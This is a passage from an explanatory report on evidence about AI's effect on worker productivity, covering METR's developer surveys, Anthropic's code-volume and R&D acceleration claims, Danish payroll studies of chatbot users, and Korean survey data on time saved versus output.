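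Even the lower figures are far above the American survey's average saving of 5.5% of working time, which makes a person about 1.06 times as fast. But METR's respondents were not typical workers, and half of them regularly used Claude Code. They were not typical programmers either, since only about 2% of the people METR invited by email replied.

There are also signs that some respondents exaggerated. Seven claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their answers, possibly too much. The median respondent also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was recording a slowdown among a different group of developers.

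Anthropic asks its own staff similar questions, and in March 2026 the median answer was a fourfold gain in output. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, citing its sample size, its question framing and how hard it is for people to judge such things accurately.

### Eight times as much code

Counts of code don't rely on self-reports, and they have risen sharply. In June, Fortune (2026) reported, citing a post by Anthropic, that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase and that its engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025. According to the notes site jc-aiwiki, Anthropic said the eightfold figure was an overstatement.

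Lines of code are a poor measure of output. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, but they took longer to finish. AI may write 30 lines where a person would have written 20, and a colleague may have to read the extra lines. With AI, people also write programs they would not have bothered with before. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives examples from METR's office, such as charting how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, or redoing a whole project's statistics for a single check.

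Kwa estimated what an eightfold increase in code would mean for research. The simplest calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI does nothing for the other half, and that a given percentage increase in code always adds the same percentage to total output. Under those assumptions, a researcher's total output grows by a factor of 2.8, the square root of eight. Correcting for wordier code lowers this figure, because dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, a rough estimate from the first trial, leaves only 4.4 times as much useful code as before.

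Research also depends on computing power, which faster coding does not provide. Kwa cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of AI research rises with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55. Combining these steps gives a number much smaller than eight.

| Step | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code per person | 8 times |
| Useful code, after correcting for wordiness | 4.4 times |
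| A researcher's total output, if coding was half the job | 2.1 times |
| Pace of research, with the same computing power | 1.5 times |

The gain shrinks over these steps, and the final figure depends on the assumptions. Kwa thinks wordiness explains less of the growth than assumed here. In late 2025, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, and code per person was 2.5 times its old level. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the old level. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

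The 2.8 figure changes little if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than the simple version assumes. If more code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will spend less time coding. An eightfold increase in code would then require AI to make each hour of coding more than 20 times as productive, which would free a great deal of time for thinking. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend nearly all day coding, and a fourfold gain per hour is enough to produce the same increase in code. In either case, their total output is between about 2.7 and 3.1 times the old level.

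But that argument relies on researchers dividing their time sensibly. Kwa acknowledges that researchers may write too much code because it has become fun. The 2025 trial is a reason to take this seriously, since its developers kept using a tool that slowed them down.

More code also creates more work for the people who approve it. The Decoder reported that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic by June. Across the software industry, Google's DORA research programme linked AI adoption to faster software delivery but also to greater instability, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*.

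### Faster research at Anthropic

The best current evidence of a large gain comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether Anthropic's AI models were improving faster. Anthropic's engineers write code to build these models, so if the engineers have become much more productive, the models should be improving faster.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including test scores for models that Anthropic had not released. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

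The main public measurement is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the most recent unreleased models raised the figure from about 1.7 to 1.9, and argues that someone looking only at public models could still have seen a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

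A faster pace could have causes other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that growth in computing power for training does not explain it. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI would have added about 80% to the old pace and everything else about 20%.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even so, this is stronger support for a large gain than any survey, because it concerns the work produced and comes from outside researchers who took no payment from the company. It also fits the faster pace of research that Kwa had predicted months earlier from code volume alone.

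METR compared how quickly test scores rose in two periods, which still doesn't measure output per paid hour. The company's staff and computing power also changed between the two periods. Test scores favour tasks with clear answers, so even if they rise twice as quickly, the models may not be improving twice as quickly at messier work.

### From coding agents to chat assistants

AI agents have unusual advantages in software. An agent can open the whole project, change it, run the tests and try again when something fails, often before a person has looked at the result. A chat assistant drafting a difficult letter has no similar test to check whether the letter is tactful.

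The users are also unusual. Anthropic found in a study of about 400,000 sessions that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. That is roughly three times as long as the average American who uses generative AI at work spends with such tools. Anthropic's engineers know better than almost anyone what the models can do, and they can use models unavailable outside the company. They can also change how their teams work to suit the tools, which was hard for participants in the Copilot trial.

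The slowdown METR found in 2025 is also weak evidence about ordinary office work. Few people who ask a chatbot to summarise a report have five years' experience with its subject or face reviewers as strict as those of a major open-source project. An office worker dealing with an unfamiliar subject can gain more from a rough answer than METR's developers could, but is also less likely to notice when it is wrong.

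## Denmark: chatbot use compared with payroll records

Workers can misjudge how much faster AI makes them, but payroll records do not depend on their judgement. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used Danish records to check whether people who use chatbots at work had started to earn more or work fewer hours. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, neither had happened.

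### A survey matched to pay and hours

In late 2024, Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 accountants, customer support staff, financial advisers, HR staff, IT support staff, journalists, legal staff, marketers, office clerks, software developers and teachers to answer a survey about AI chatbots. The researchers chose these 11 occupations because chatbots can save time on at least one typical task in each. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces completed the survey. Roughly 60% of them had used a chatbot for work at least once, and most of those had used ChatGPT.

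The researchers could match almost every response to the tax authorities' monthly records of that person's pay, hours and occupation. The figures for pay and hours therefore come from these records, though those for chatbot use and time saved are self-reported.

Only 22% of the people invited finished the survey. To check whether willing respondents differed from reluctant ones, the researchers randomly varied the lottery prize for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. The largest prize raised the completion rate from about 20% to 23%, and answers were similar across prize levels. This suggests that people who needed a larger prize to take part resembled the other respondents, but it is weak evidence about the three-quarters who did not finish even for the largest prize.

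### Employers who encourage, supply and train

About 43% of respondents said their employer encouraged chatbot use, 21% that it was allowed but not encouraged, and 6% that it was banned.

Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had tried one for work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied one and trained staff to use it, 93% had tried one and 28% used one daily. These figures are adjusted for occupation, age, sex and experience. Where employers took only one of these measures, 76% of workers had tried a chatbot with encouragement, 69% with training and 57% with a company chatbot.

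Time savings varied much less with employer support than use did. Among people who had used a chatbot, 15% of those without any support and 19% of those with all three kinds said it saved them more than an hour on the days they used it. The share who saved any time was 70% without support and about 82% with all three kinds. Support may help individual users more than these figures suggest, because it also brings in people who have less use for a chatbot, which lowers the average.

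The link between encouragement and time saved may also be overstated, because workers who like chatbots may be more likely to notice, or imagine, that their boss likes them too. To check, the researchers measured encouragement by what a worker's colleagues said about the employer. Encouragement was still associated with much more use, but the difference in the share of users who saved time fell from ten percentage points to about five, with a range of uncertainty that included zero.

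About 64% of users who received training without encouragement said they saved time, a slightly lower share than among users who received no support at all. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that such courses aim more to prevent misuse than to speed up work. Trained workers were especially likely to have new tasks involving ethics and compliance. In the Northeastern survey of American workers, trained users were more likely to save time, but the survey did not separate training from encouragement.

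Many Danish employers were still giving staff little guidance on AI in 2026. In Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026), a survey of Danish employees, half had no clear expectations to follow about how to use it. Almost half said their employer had made AI tools available, and one in five used AI daily.

### Pay before and after ChatGPT

Danes who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar people in the same occupation who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more. But both groups already earned more before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, by about the same amounts, so chatbots cannot have caused the differences.

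Humlum and Vestergaard compare this with an older debate. Krueger found in 1993 that people who used computers at work earned more. In 1997, DiNardo and Pischke challenged the idea that computers were the reason, in "The Returns to Computer Use Revisited: Have Pencils Changed the Wage Structure Too?"

Users' lead over non-users stayed roughly the same after ChatGPT's release, so the difference-in-differences estimate is close to zero. The researchers found no effect on monthly earnings, hourly wages or recorded hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 2%.

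The main assumption is that the two groups' pay would otherwise have grown at the same rate. This is open to some doubt because users' pay was already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, so the researchers estimated that earlier trend and subtracted it. But if chatbots raised pay gradually, the subtraction would also remove part of the real effect. Without it, the monthly estimates rule out effects larger than 3%, which is a safer figure.

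Another check compares workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with similar workers elsewhere. The encouraged workers were 36 percentage points more likely to use chatbots, but their pay grew no faster. The check groups workers by their employer's policy rather than their own chatbot use because the policy is less likely to depend on whether a worker was already heading for a raise. Policies also varied a lot between firms, and firms' age, size, productivity and ownership explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations.

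The comparison would miss a change that affected users and non-users equally, such as a rise in pay for all marketers. Any such change seems unlikely to have been large, because the 11 occupations' combined share of all Danish earnings stayed stable and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

The researchers found no clear effect among daily users, people who had started in ChatGPT's first year, or people who reported saving more than an hour on each day of use. The main comparison counts anyone who had ever used a chatbot for work, so on its own, its average of zero could also conceal gains for the heaviest users. The researchers also found no clear effect in any of the 11 occupations, although those estimates are less precise.

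### How much of a productivity gain reaches pay

The average Danish user reported saving 3.0% of their working hours. The researchers calculated this from how often people used a chatbot and how much time they said it saved on those days. For example, someone who used a chatbot once a week and reported saving between 15 minutes and an hour each time would count as saving the midpoint, 37.5 minutes, or 1.6% of a 40-hour week.

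Time savings ranged from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketers. The Danish average is lower than the 5.4% that American users reported in an earlier round of Bick and colleagues' survey. This is partly because the Danish figure includes people who had used a chatbot only a few times, while the American one covers people who had used AI in the past week.

Economists call the share of a productivity gain that reaches workers' pay the "pass-through". In a textbook competitive labour market, someone who becomes 3% more productive by her own efforts soon earns 3% more, because other employers would pay her that much. In real labour markets, pass-through is usually far lower. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, cites research that found pass-through of 5% to 15% for gains made by a whole firm, and a Swedish estimate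 of 26% for gains made by an individual worker.

Suppose the 3% time saving made users 3% more productive. The expected rise in pay then depends on the pass-through.

| Pass-through | Expected rise in pay | Ruled out by a 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (low estimate for firms) | 0.15% | No |
| 15% (high estimate for firms) | 0.45% | No |
| 26% (Swedish estimate for individuals) | 0.8% | No |
| 100% (textbook competitive market) | 3% | Yes |

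The records therefore rule out the textbook case but none of the more realistic ones. Even if every user had become 3% more productive, this study would probably have found no effect on pay.

The result for people who reported large savings is only slightly stronger evidence. The survey asked how much time they saved on the days they used a chatbot, so this group includes people who used one once a week. A weekly user who saves 90 minutes each time saves less than 4% of her working week, and at the Swedish pass-through her pay would rise by about 1%. A daily user who saves 90 minutes each day saves 19% of her working time, so her pay would rise by about 5%, which would be much easier to detect.

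Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) also estimated the pass-through directly, by asking workers whether chatbots had changed their earnings and by how much. About 97% said chatbots had made no difference to their earnings. The researchers compared the answers with the time workers said they saved, and estimated a pass-through of 3% where employers did not encourage chatbots and 7% where they did. They advise caution because the payroll data are not precise enough to confirm such small effects. Workers may also not know why they got a raise, since an employer can reward better work without mentioning chatbots.

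Several things could keep the pass-through low. A worker who started using ChatGPT on her own may find it hard to argue for a raise if her employer hasn't endorsed it. Time saved on one task may also be worth little until her employer gives her other useful work. Fixed pay scales are a less complete explanation, because the researchers found no clear effect for either teachers or software developers. Most teachers' pay comes from central agreements, while software developers negotiate theirs within the firm.

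### Why flat pay can hide higher output

The Danish study has no measure of output after ChatGPT's release, because its data on firms' revenue and other finances end in 2022.

Suppose a marketing team produces 100 campaigns a year without a chatbot and 103 with one, for the same hours and pay. Its productivity has risen by 3%, but its payroll records are unchanged. The employer may keep the gain as profit or pass it on to customers through lower prices. The records would also be unchanged if the team still produced 100 campaigns and took longer breaks, or if the chatbot saved no time.

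Firms could also have produced the same amount with fewer people, which payroll records can show. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, and found no difference in the growth of total hours or total wages. They could rule out effects larger than 2% on total hours.

That limit is close to the largest effect one would expect. In the 2025 version, 83% of workers used chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 47% elsewhere. If users saved 4% of their hours in workplaces that encouraged chatbots and 2% in others, the encouraging workplaces would save an extra 2.4% of all hours. The study can therefore just about rule out that employers turned all of that extra saving into job cuts, but not that they turned half of it into cuts.

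### Young workers and evidence from other countries

Fewer young people now work in some of the jobs most exposed to AI. In the United States, a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reports a 19% employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, according to Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*

Denmark shows a similar pattern. In the 11 occupations, workers aged 22 to 25 made up about 8% of employment in October 2022, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points by the end of 2024. It did not fall faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, and the estimates rule out an extra fall of more than a third of a point. Since about 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, encouragement could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), or less than a quarter of the overall fall.

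This comparison would miss employers who stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to replace them, whether or not they encouraged their current staff to use it. American research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger did find slower hiring of junior workers within firms, but they identified adopters from job adverts asking for AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such adverts reliably show who uses an ordinary chatbot.

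Other causes are plausible. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found similar patterns of employment, hiring and departures around earlier American recessions. Facius and Iacono (2026) concluded in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI* that an apparent decline in Norway after 2022 at least partly continued older trends. Humlum and Vestergaard cite Kauhanen and Rouvinen's study of Finnish population data, which found no unusual change in hours or earnings in exposed occupations. Unlike the Danish survey data, which show which workers used AI, the Finnish result is about occupations that could use it.

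These results do not rule out modest job losses. Meng and Chen calculate that if only young workers lost jobs, the Danish results are consistent with losses equal to about a third of the time chatbots saved. They also re-estimated two US comparisons of more and less exposed occupations. Neither could rule out that employers had cut employment in proportion to all the time saved, because AI saved so few hours that even a cut of that size would have been hard to detect.

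### New tasks and saved time

Among users whose employers offered no support, 8% said chatbots had given them new kinds of tasks, compared with about 17% of those whose employers actively supported chatbot use. The true shares may be higher, because the survey asked whether chatbots had increased people's workload, and someone who had swapped old tasks for new ones could have answered no.

About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, such as writing product descriptions with a chatbot. Another 35% involved reviewing chatbots' output or making sure people used them properly. Most of the others involved fitting chatbots into existing work, for example by giving a coding assistant feedback and examples from a particular project.

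Some of these tasks add to output, while others are extra work that doesn't. A teacher who spends an hour checking homework for AI writing has more to do, but her pupils do not learn more than they did before chatbots existed. About 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot said chatbots had added to their workload. Surveying only users about time saved would miss this extra work.

People who reported saving more time were also more likely to report new tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard see this as one reason hours and employment did not change, since employers may have filled the saved time with other work. They report that 85% of users who saved time spent it on other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure.

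The 85% figure is a share of people, so it does not show how much of the saved time would go to other tasks, or whether those tasks would be useful. The survey asked what people *expected* to do if a chatbot saved time on a task, and they could choose several answers. Someone who expected to spend ten minutes of a saved hour on other work could have chosen the same answer as someone who expected to spend the whole hour on it.

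### Moves into better-paid occupations

Of the outcomes in the payroll records, only occupation clearly changed. The researchers took each worker's occupation in December 2024 and measured how much they had worked in it each month since 2021. For example, someone who moved into full-time IT support in 2024 would show no hours in that occupation in 2022 and full-time hours by December 2024. Between November 2022 and December 2024, chatbot users' hours in their December 2024 occupation rose more than non-users' did, by about 4% of a full-time job. That is roughly the difference expected if four more in every 100 users had changed occupation.

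The link was strongest among IT support workers and, less clearly, office clerks. These workers can often choose their own tools and do not need formal qualifications. Teachers and accountants, who need years of education, showed no such link. This fits several experiments in which chatbots helped inexperienced people most, and suggests that a chatbot could help someone handle an unfamiliar job.

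Changing jobs could also lead people to use chatbots, because they have more to look up in a new job. Users and non-users changed occupations at similar rates before ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that users were already more prone to move, but doesn't show whether chatbot use caused the moves or resulted from them.

Chatbot users who changed occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. The comparison group was everyone in Denmark with a job at both dates, and most of them had not changed occupation, so the gap doesn't show that chatbots raised users' earnings. A fairer comparison would be with people who changed occupation without using a chatbot. Only about three of the 12 points came from moving to occupations with higher average wages, and the rest could reflect promotions, longer hours or the usual pay rise from changing jobs.

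### From "small effects" to "rapid currents"

The study's title and emphasis changed between May 2025 and March 2026, though its main finding did not.

| | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records end | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Average time saved by users | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Average effects on pay ruled out | Above 1% | Above 2% |
| Main explanation for flat pay | Small time savings and weak pass-through | Employers reorganise tasks before pay or hours change |

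Both versions use the same survey from late 2024, so the slightly higher time saving does not mean chatbots had improved. The looser limit on the effect on pay probably comes from changes in method. The newer version estimates the effect for each year separately and compares users only with non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbots, which leaves less data for each estimate.

The 2025 version presented its results as challenging predictions that AI would soon transform the labour market. The 2026 version reports the same flat pay and hours but argues that a transformation is already under way, likening it to the early stage of a productivity J-curve. The new tasks and job moves support the claim that work is changing, but they are not evidence that pay or output will rise later. Some of the new tasks, such as writing a policy on chatbot use, may be needed only when chatbots are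 introduced. Others, such as checking chatbots' output, could last as long as people use them.

The National Bureau of Economic Research published the study as working paper 33777 in 2025. Humlum and Vestergaard's new title and abstract now appear under the same number and year, so a citation of the 2025 working paper may refer to either the 1% limit or the 2% limit.

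## South Korea: time saved without more output, and why workers adopt anyway

The Danish records covered pay and hours, so they could not show whether chatbot users produced more. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Donghyun Suh and Samil Oh, economists at South Korea's central bank, asked workers directly about their output. Users of generative AI said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, but those who saved more time did not report larger increases in output.

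Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 workers online in May and June 2025. Of these, 51.8% had ever used generative AI for work and 37.4% had used it in the past week. The past-week users reported saving 3.8% of their working time. Averaged across all workers, the saving was 1.4%, close to the 1.6% that Americans reported in early 2025.

In a 40-hour week, 3.8% is about an hour and a half, but few people saved that amount. About half of users saved almost nothing, a small group saved more than 20% of their time, and a few said AI had slowed them down. For a typical user, a single task accounted for about 70% of the time saved.

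### Separate questions about time and output

Respondents gave their total hours at work and the hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. They then chose their main tasks from a list for their occupation and said how generative AI had changed the weekly hours each task took, for example by 30 minutes less a day, five days a week. The researchers added up these changes and divided the total by the person's actual working hours.

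Respondents reported their current output on a scale where 100 was their output before using generative AI, so 120 meant 20% more. Most surveys cover only time, leaving readers to assume that output rose to match.

Time saved and change in output had almost no linear relationship, with a correlation of 0.008.

36.1% of users said their output had fallen. Some said they were not yet used to the tools, but others may have misunderstood the question. For example, an official who now has AI draft a fifth of his letters might report that his own output had fallen by a fifth, even though his office sends as many letters as before.

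### How much the near-zero correlation proves

Suh, Oh and Yoon (2026), in *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가?* ("Does AI adoption raise productivity?"), reanalysed the same survey and found a correlation of 0.00, but warned that the output figures may contain random errors. People find it hard to put a number on their own output, and random errors in their answers would hide a real link.

Judging by the margins of error in the first paper, the answers about output varied perhaps six or seven times as much as the answers about time. With that much variation, the correlation would have been only about 0.15 even if every 1% of time saved had added 1% to output, so a correlation of 0.008 is less striking than it sounds.

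A better measure is how much extra output went with each extra 1% of time saved. Suh and Oh estimate this at zero, with a margin of error of about 0.32 either way. Taken at face value, the survey suggests that no more than about a third of the saved time became extra output. Random errors in the answers about output widen the margin but don't bias the estimate towards zero. Random errors in the answers about time do, and if they made up half of the variation in reported savings, the limit would be about two-thirds.

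The way the survey measured time is a more serious problem. Suppose two translators each spend ten hours a week translating, and AI cuts the time per page by 20%. One translates the same number of pages in eight hours, so she reports two hours saved and no change in output. The other keeps translating for ten hours, so he reports no time saved and 25% more output. A sample of people like these two would show a negative correlation between time saved and output, even though AI had enabled half of them to produce more in the same hours.

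Suh and Oh do not report the average change in output, which would help settle the matter. The later analysis also compared Korean industries, using official productivity figures instead of workers' answers. Between late 2022 and late 2025, productivity did not grow faster in industries that used more AI (correlation −0.10). But the comparison covered fewer than 20 industries, so it could easily miss a gain of 1% or 2%.

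Suh and colleagues estimate that South Korea's productivity would have risen by about 1.0% if workers had put all the saved time into production. The economy grew by 3.9% between late 2022 and mid-2025, and the researchers say AI could in theory account for up to 1.0 percentage point of that growth. AI's contribution would be smaller if workers spent some of the saved time on leisure. Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch* instead took the estimate to mean that the economy could have grown by 4.9%.

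### Did workers take the time as leisure?

Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as "on-the-job leisure", or time at work spent not working. In their model, workers care about pay, leisure and how fulfilling their tasks are, and pay is fixed. A clerk who has to settle 40 claims a day therefore earns no more by settling 42. But if AI helps her finish the 40 by four o'clock, she gains an hour of rest.

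The survey supports only part of this conclusion. Among users, leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. That is a third of the hour and a half they saved. The rest may have gone into other tasks or shorter days. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so the figure for leisure is based on workers' own accounts of what AI had changed.

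Workers may not have chosen some of this "leisure". The survey counted idle time as time not working, whatever the reason. An analyst who finishes a report on Tuesday instead of Wednesday may have nothing to do until her manager approves it on Thursday. Suh and colleagues list such bottlenecks among the possible reasons output did not rise.

Danish workers gave a very different account. Humlum and Vestergaard found that among users who said chatbots saved them time, 7.2% expected to use the saved time for more breaks and 5.8% for more leisure, so at most 13% expected to use it for either.

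These answers count against leisure as the main explanation, but not decisively. They are only expectations, and workers may not want to admit they would rest. The Korean survey avoided that problem by calculating leisure from people's hours. The Danish figure is also a share of people, not of time, so if the people who save the most time are also the most likely to rest, 13% of users could account for a third of the saved hours.

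A December 2026 survey for the video-meeting company Zoom seems to support the Korean reading. *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* (Royle) reports that 80% of the AI users surveyed would spend the time they gained on a real break. But this too is about what people would do, and the survey dealt largely with missed lunch breaks, which would have made respondents think of breaks. Zoom also sells AI tools, so it benefits from the idea that they free up time for breaks.

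Suh and colleagues cite an experiment with professional illustrators, which is better evidence because it recorded what people did. With generative AI, the illustrators produced better work in a given amount of time, but further effort improved it less than it did without AI. Many stopped sooner, and some ended up with worse pictures.

### The self-employed and professionals

If fixed pay explains the Korean result, people who earn more by producing more should turn more of their saved time into output. The 2026 analysis found signs of this. For each 1% of time saved, the change in output was about 1.0 percentage points higher for self-employed people than for employees. It was 0.7 points higher for professionals than for office workers, and 0.5 points higher for the half of users who spent the most time with AI than for the half who spent the least.

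These figures are differences between groups, so they do not show that output rose in any of them. The analysis compares everyone with a reference group of older, less educated women with office jobs in manufacturing who use AI relatively little. In that group, each 1% of time saved went with a fall in output of about 0.8%, though the estimate is very uncertain. For a self-employed person who was otherwise similar, the figure would be a rise of about 0.3%. The researchers and Asia Business Daily go further than these estimates allow when they describe productivity gains among the self-employed.

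Chance may also explain some of the differences. The researchers tested 32, and seven met a loose threshold for statistical significance, which about three would meet by chance. One of the seven contradicts the model in the first paper. In the survey, people whose working hours respond strongly to pay turned less of their saved time into output, but the model implies they should turn more. The result for the self-employed fits the idea that incentives matter, but it needs confirming with records of what people produced.

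### What workers gain from using AI

Workers will use a chatbot if its benefits to them outweigh its drawbacks, even if their employer gains nothing. It may save them time or effort, improve their work or make a dull task more enjoyable. The drawbacks include having to learn to use it, any subscription they pay for themselves and the risk of an embarrassing mistake. Output affects their decision only if they share in the benefit or care about it for other reasons.

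For example, an HR officer dreads writing the monthly absence report, which takes her an hour. With a chatbot it takes half an hour, and she spends the other half-hour having coffee with a colleague. Her employer gets the same report for the same pay. She might keep using the chatbot if the report took longer with it, because she finds correcting a draft less unpleasant than starting from a blank page. Humlum and Vestergaard allow for this in the theoretical appendix to their study, where workers may adopt a chatbot that makes them less productive if they enjoy using it enough.

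In the Korean survey, people's satisfaction with their work was linked much more strongly to time saved than to output. Suh and Oh asked how generative AI had changed their satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to 5. Saving 10% more time went with a score about 0.4 points higher, and producing 10% more with a score only 0.07 points higher. People who like AI may give favourable answers to every question, but that alone would not explain why the link with time was over five times as strong.

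About 76% of Danish users said chatbots saved them time, but many also reported other benefits from them, with 53% citing better quality work, 48% greater creativity and 20% greater job satisfaction. Employers may also benefit from better work, and from greater job satisfaction if it makes staff less likely to leave. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers might even accept a more pleasant job in place of a raise, which would be another reason pay did not change in the Danish records.

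Korean figures suggest that workers often adopt AI before their employers do. Kim, in *Bank of Korea report*, contrasts the 51.8% of workers who had used generative AI for their job with the 9.6% of firms that had adopted AI in 2024. The gap is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures come from different years and the second counts firms instead of people, which made adoption look much lower in the American surveys too. But if many workers use AI on their own initiative rather than under pressure from their employers, widespread use is mainly evidence that workers find it worthwhile.

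### A licence can pay for itself in 45 minutes a month

Employers can also have good reason to pay for chat assistants even if output doesn't measurably rise. Suppose a licence costs $30 a month and an hour of an employee's time costs $40. The licence then pays for itself if it adds 45 minutes of useful work a month, which is only 0.43% of the about 173 hours a full-time employee works.

Employees have to save more than 45 minutes if they spend only part of the saved time on useful work.

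| Share of saved time spent on useful work | Saving needed per month | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45 minutes | 0.4% |
| Half | 1 hour 30 minutes | 0.9% |
| A third | 2 hours 15 minutes | 1.3% |
| A tenth | 7 hours 30 minutes | 4.3% |

The average Korean user's saving of 3.8%, or about 6.6 hours a month, would cover the cost in every row but the last. But the employer would lose money on licences for the half of users who saved almost nothing, unless the assistant improved their work in other ways.

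Other costs raise the threshold. If a fifth of the staff never use their licences, as in the Copilot trial, each user must save about 56 minutes to cover the cost of all the licences. A 7.5-hour training day costs $300 per person in wages. Spread over a year, that adds $25 a month and raises the original 45 minutes to about 82. Time that colleagues spend correcting the AI's mistakes would raise it further.

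Even so, the gain an employer needs to break even is usually too small to measure. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the British trade department, a randomised trial would need about 77,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that gain, a 0.43% rise in output. Good records of each person's earlier output would reduce that number, but the Copilot trial had only 7,137 people in total. The Danish study could rule out only effects on pay larger than 2%, more than four times the break-even gain.

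A firm that buys licences may therefore be making a sensible bet, but the purchase is weak evidence of how much its staff gain, because at this price a firm would buy whether it expected a gain of 0.5% or 10%. The gain is also hard to establish from studies of whole firms. Nam, another economist at the Bank of Korea, found no statistically significant effect on productivity up to five years after firms adopted AI. Spending on research and development grew faster just after adoption, but the difference faded within two or three years. Nam's study covers AI of all kinds, so it is only indirect evidence about chat assistants.

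### Why later adopters may gain less

People with the most to gain from a chatbot have the strongest reason to try it first. If they do, people who start later will gain less on average, so results from early users will overstate what later users can expect.

The appendix to the Danish study sets this out in a simple model. It ranks workers by how much they would benefit from a chatbot, and each worker adopts it if the benefit is at least as large as the cost. When the cost falls, the new users are people for whom the chatbot was not worthwhile before.

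In this invented example, the benefit workers would get from the tool falls steadily from the equivalent of five hours a month at the top of the ranking to one hour at the bottom. Learning and using the tool takes effort equivalent to three hours a month for every user, so the half of workers whose benefit is at least three hours adopt it. The table shows what happens if the effort falls by an hour, or if it falls by half an hour and a better model adds half an hour to everyone's benefit.

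| | At first | Cost falls by 1 hour | Cost falls by ½ hour, benefit rises by ½ hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers who use it | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Average benefit, original users | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Average benefit, new users | – | 2.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Average benefit, all users | 4 hours | 3.5 hours | 4 hours |

When only the cost falls, use rises by half but the total benefit rises by less than a third. The new users gain less on average than the original ones, so assuming equal gains would overestimate the total.

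When the model also improves, the average benefit per user stays at four hours, even though every original user is better off. This may be why savings per user stayed flat in the American survey while more workers took up AI. The average would also stay flat if the new users were much like the old ones and better models had saved nobody any extra time. Surveying the same people repeatedly would show which explanation is right.

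The model assumes that people know roughly how much they would benefit from AI and are free to choose whether to use it, but neither is always true. In the Argentine experiment, AI helped less educated people most, but in the United States workers without a degree are much less likely to use it. If many of them have not realised how it could help, or their employers do not allow it, some late adopters could gain more than the early ones did.

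Employers can also change how much people benefit. In Denmark, workplaces that encouraged chatbots had more users, and those users were more likely to report saving time. In the model, making chatbots easier to adopt could not produce this by itself, because it would bring in people who benefit less. Humlum and Vestergaard infer that encouragement made chatbots more useful, by enough to outweigh the extra users' smaller benefits. They also consider whether employers encouraged chatbots where staff already had the most to gain, but the link remained after they accounted for differences between firms and in workers' tasks.

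The benefits in this model are workers' own gains, which may be quite different from what they add to output. Suppose an early adopter saves four hours a month and spends them resting, while a later one saves two and spends them serving customers. The later adopter gains less personally but adds more to the employer's output.

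## Checking, rework and rising expectations: time that AI adds

Workers who save time with a chatbot can leave more work for other people. Suppose an analyst uses AI to write a memo in half an hour instead of an hour and a half, but each of the three colleagues who receive it spends 30 minutes longer on it than on her old memos. She saves an hour, while her colleagues lose an hour and a half in total. A survey of AI users about their own time would count only the hour she saved. AI can also add to users' own work if they take on extra tasks or their employers start to expect more.

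### Workslop

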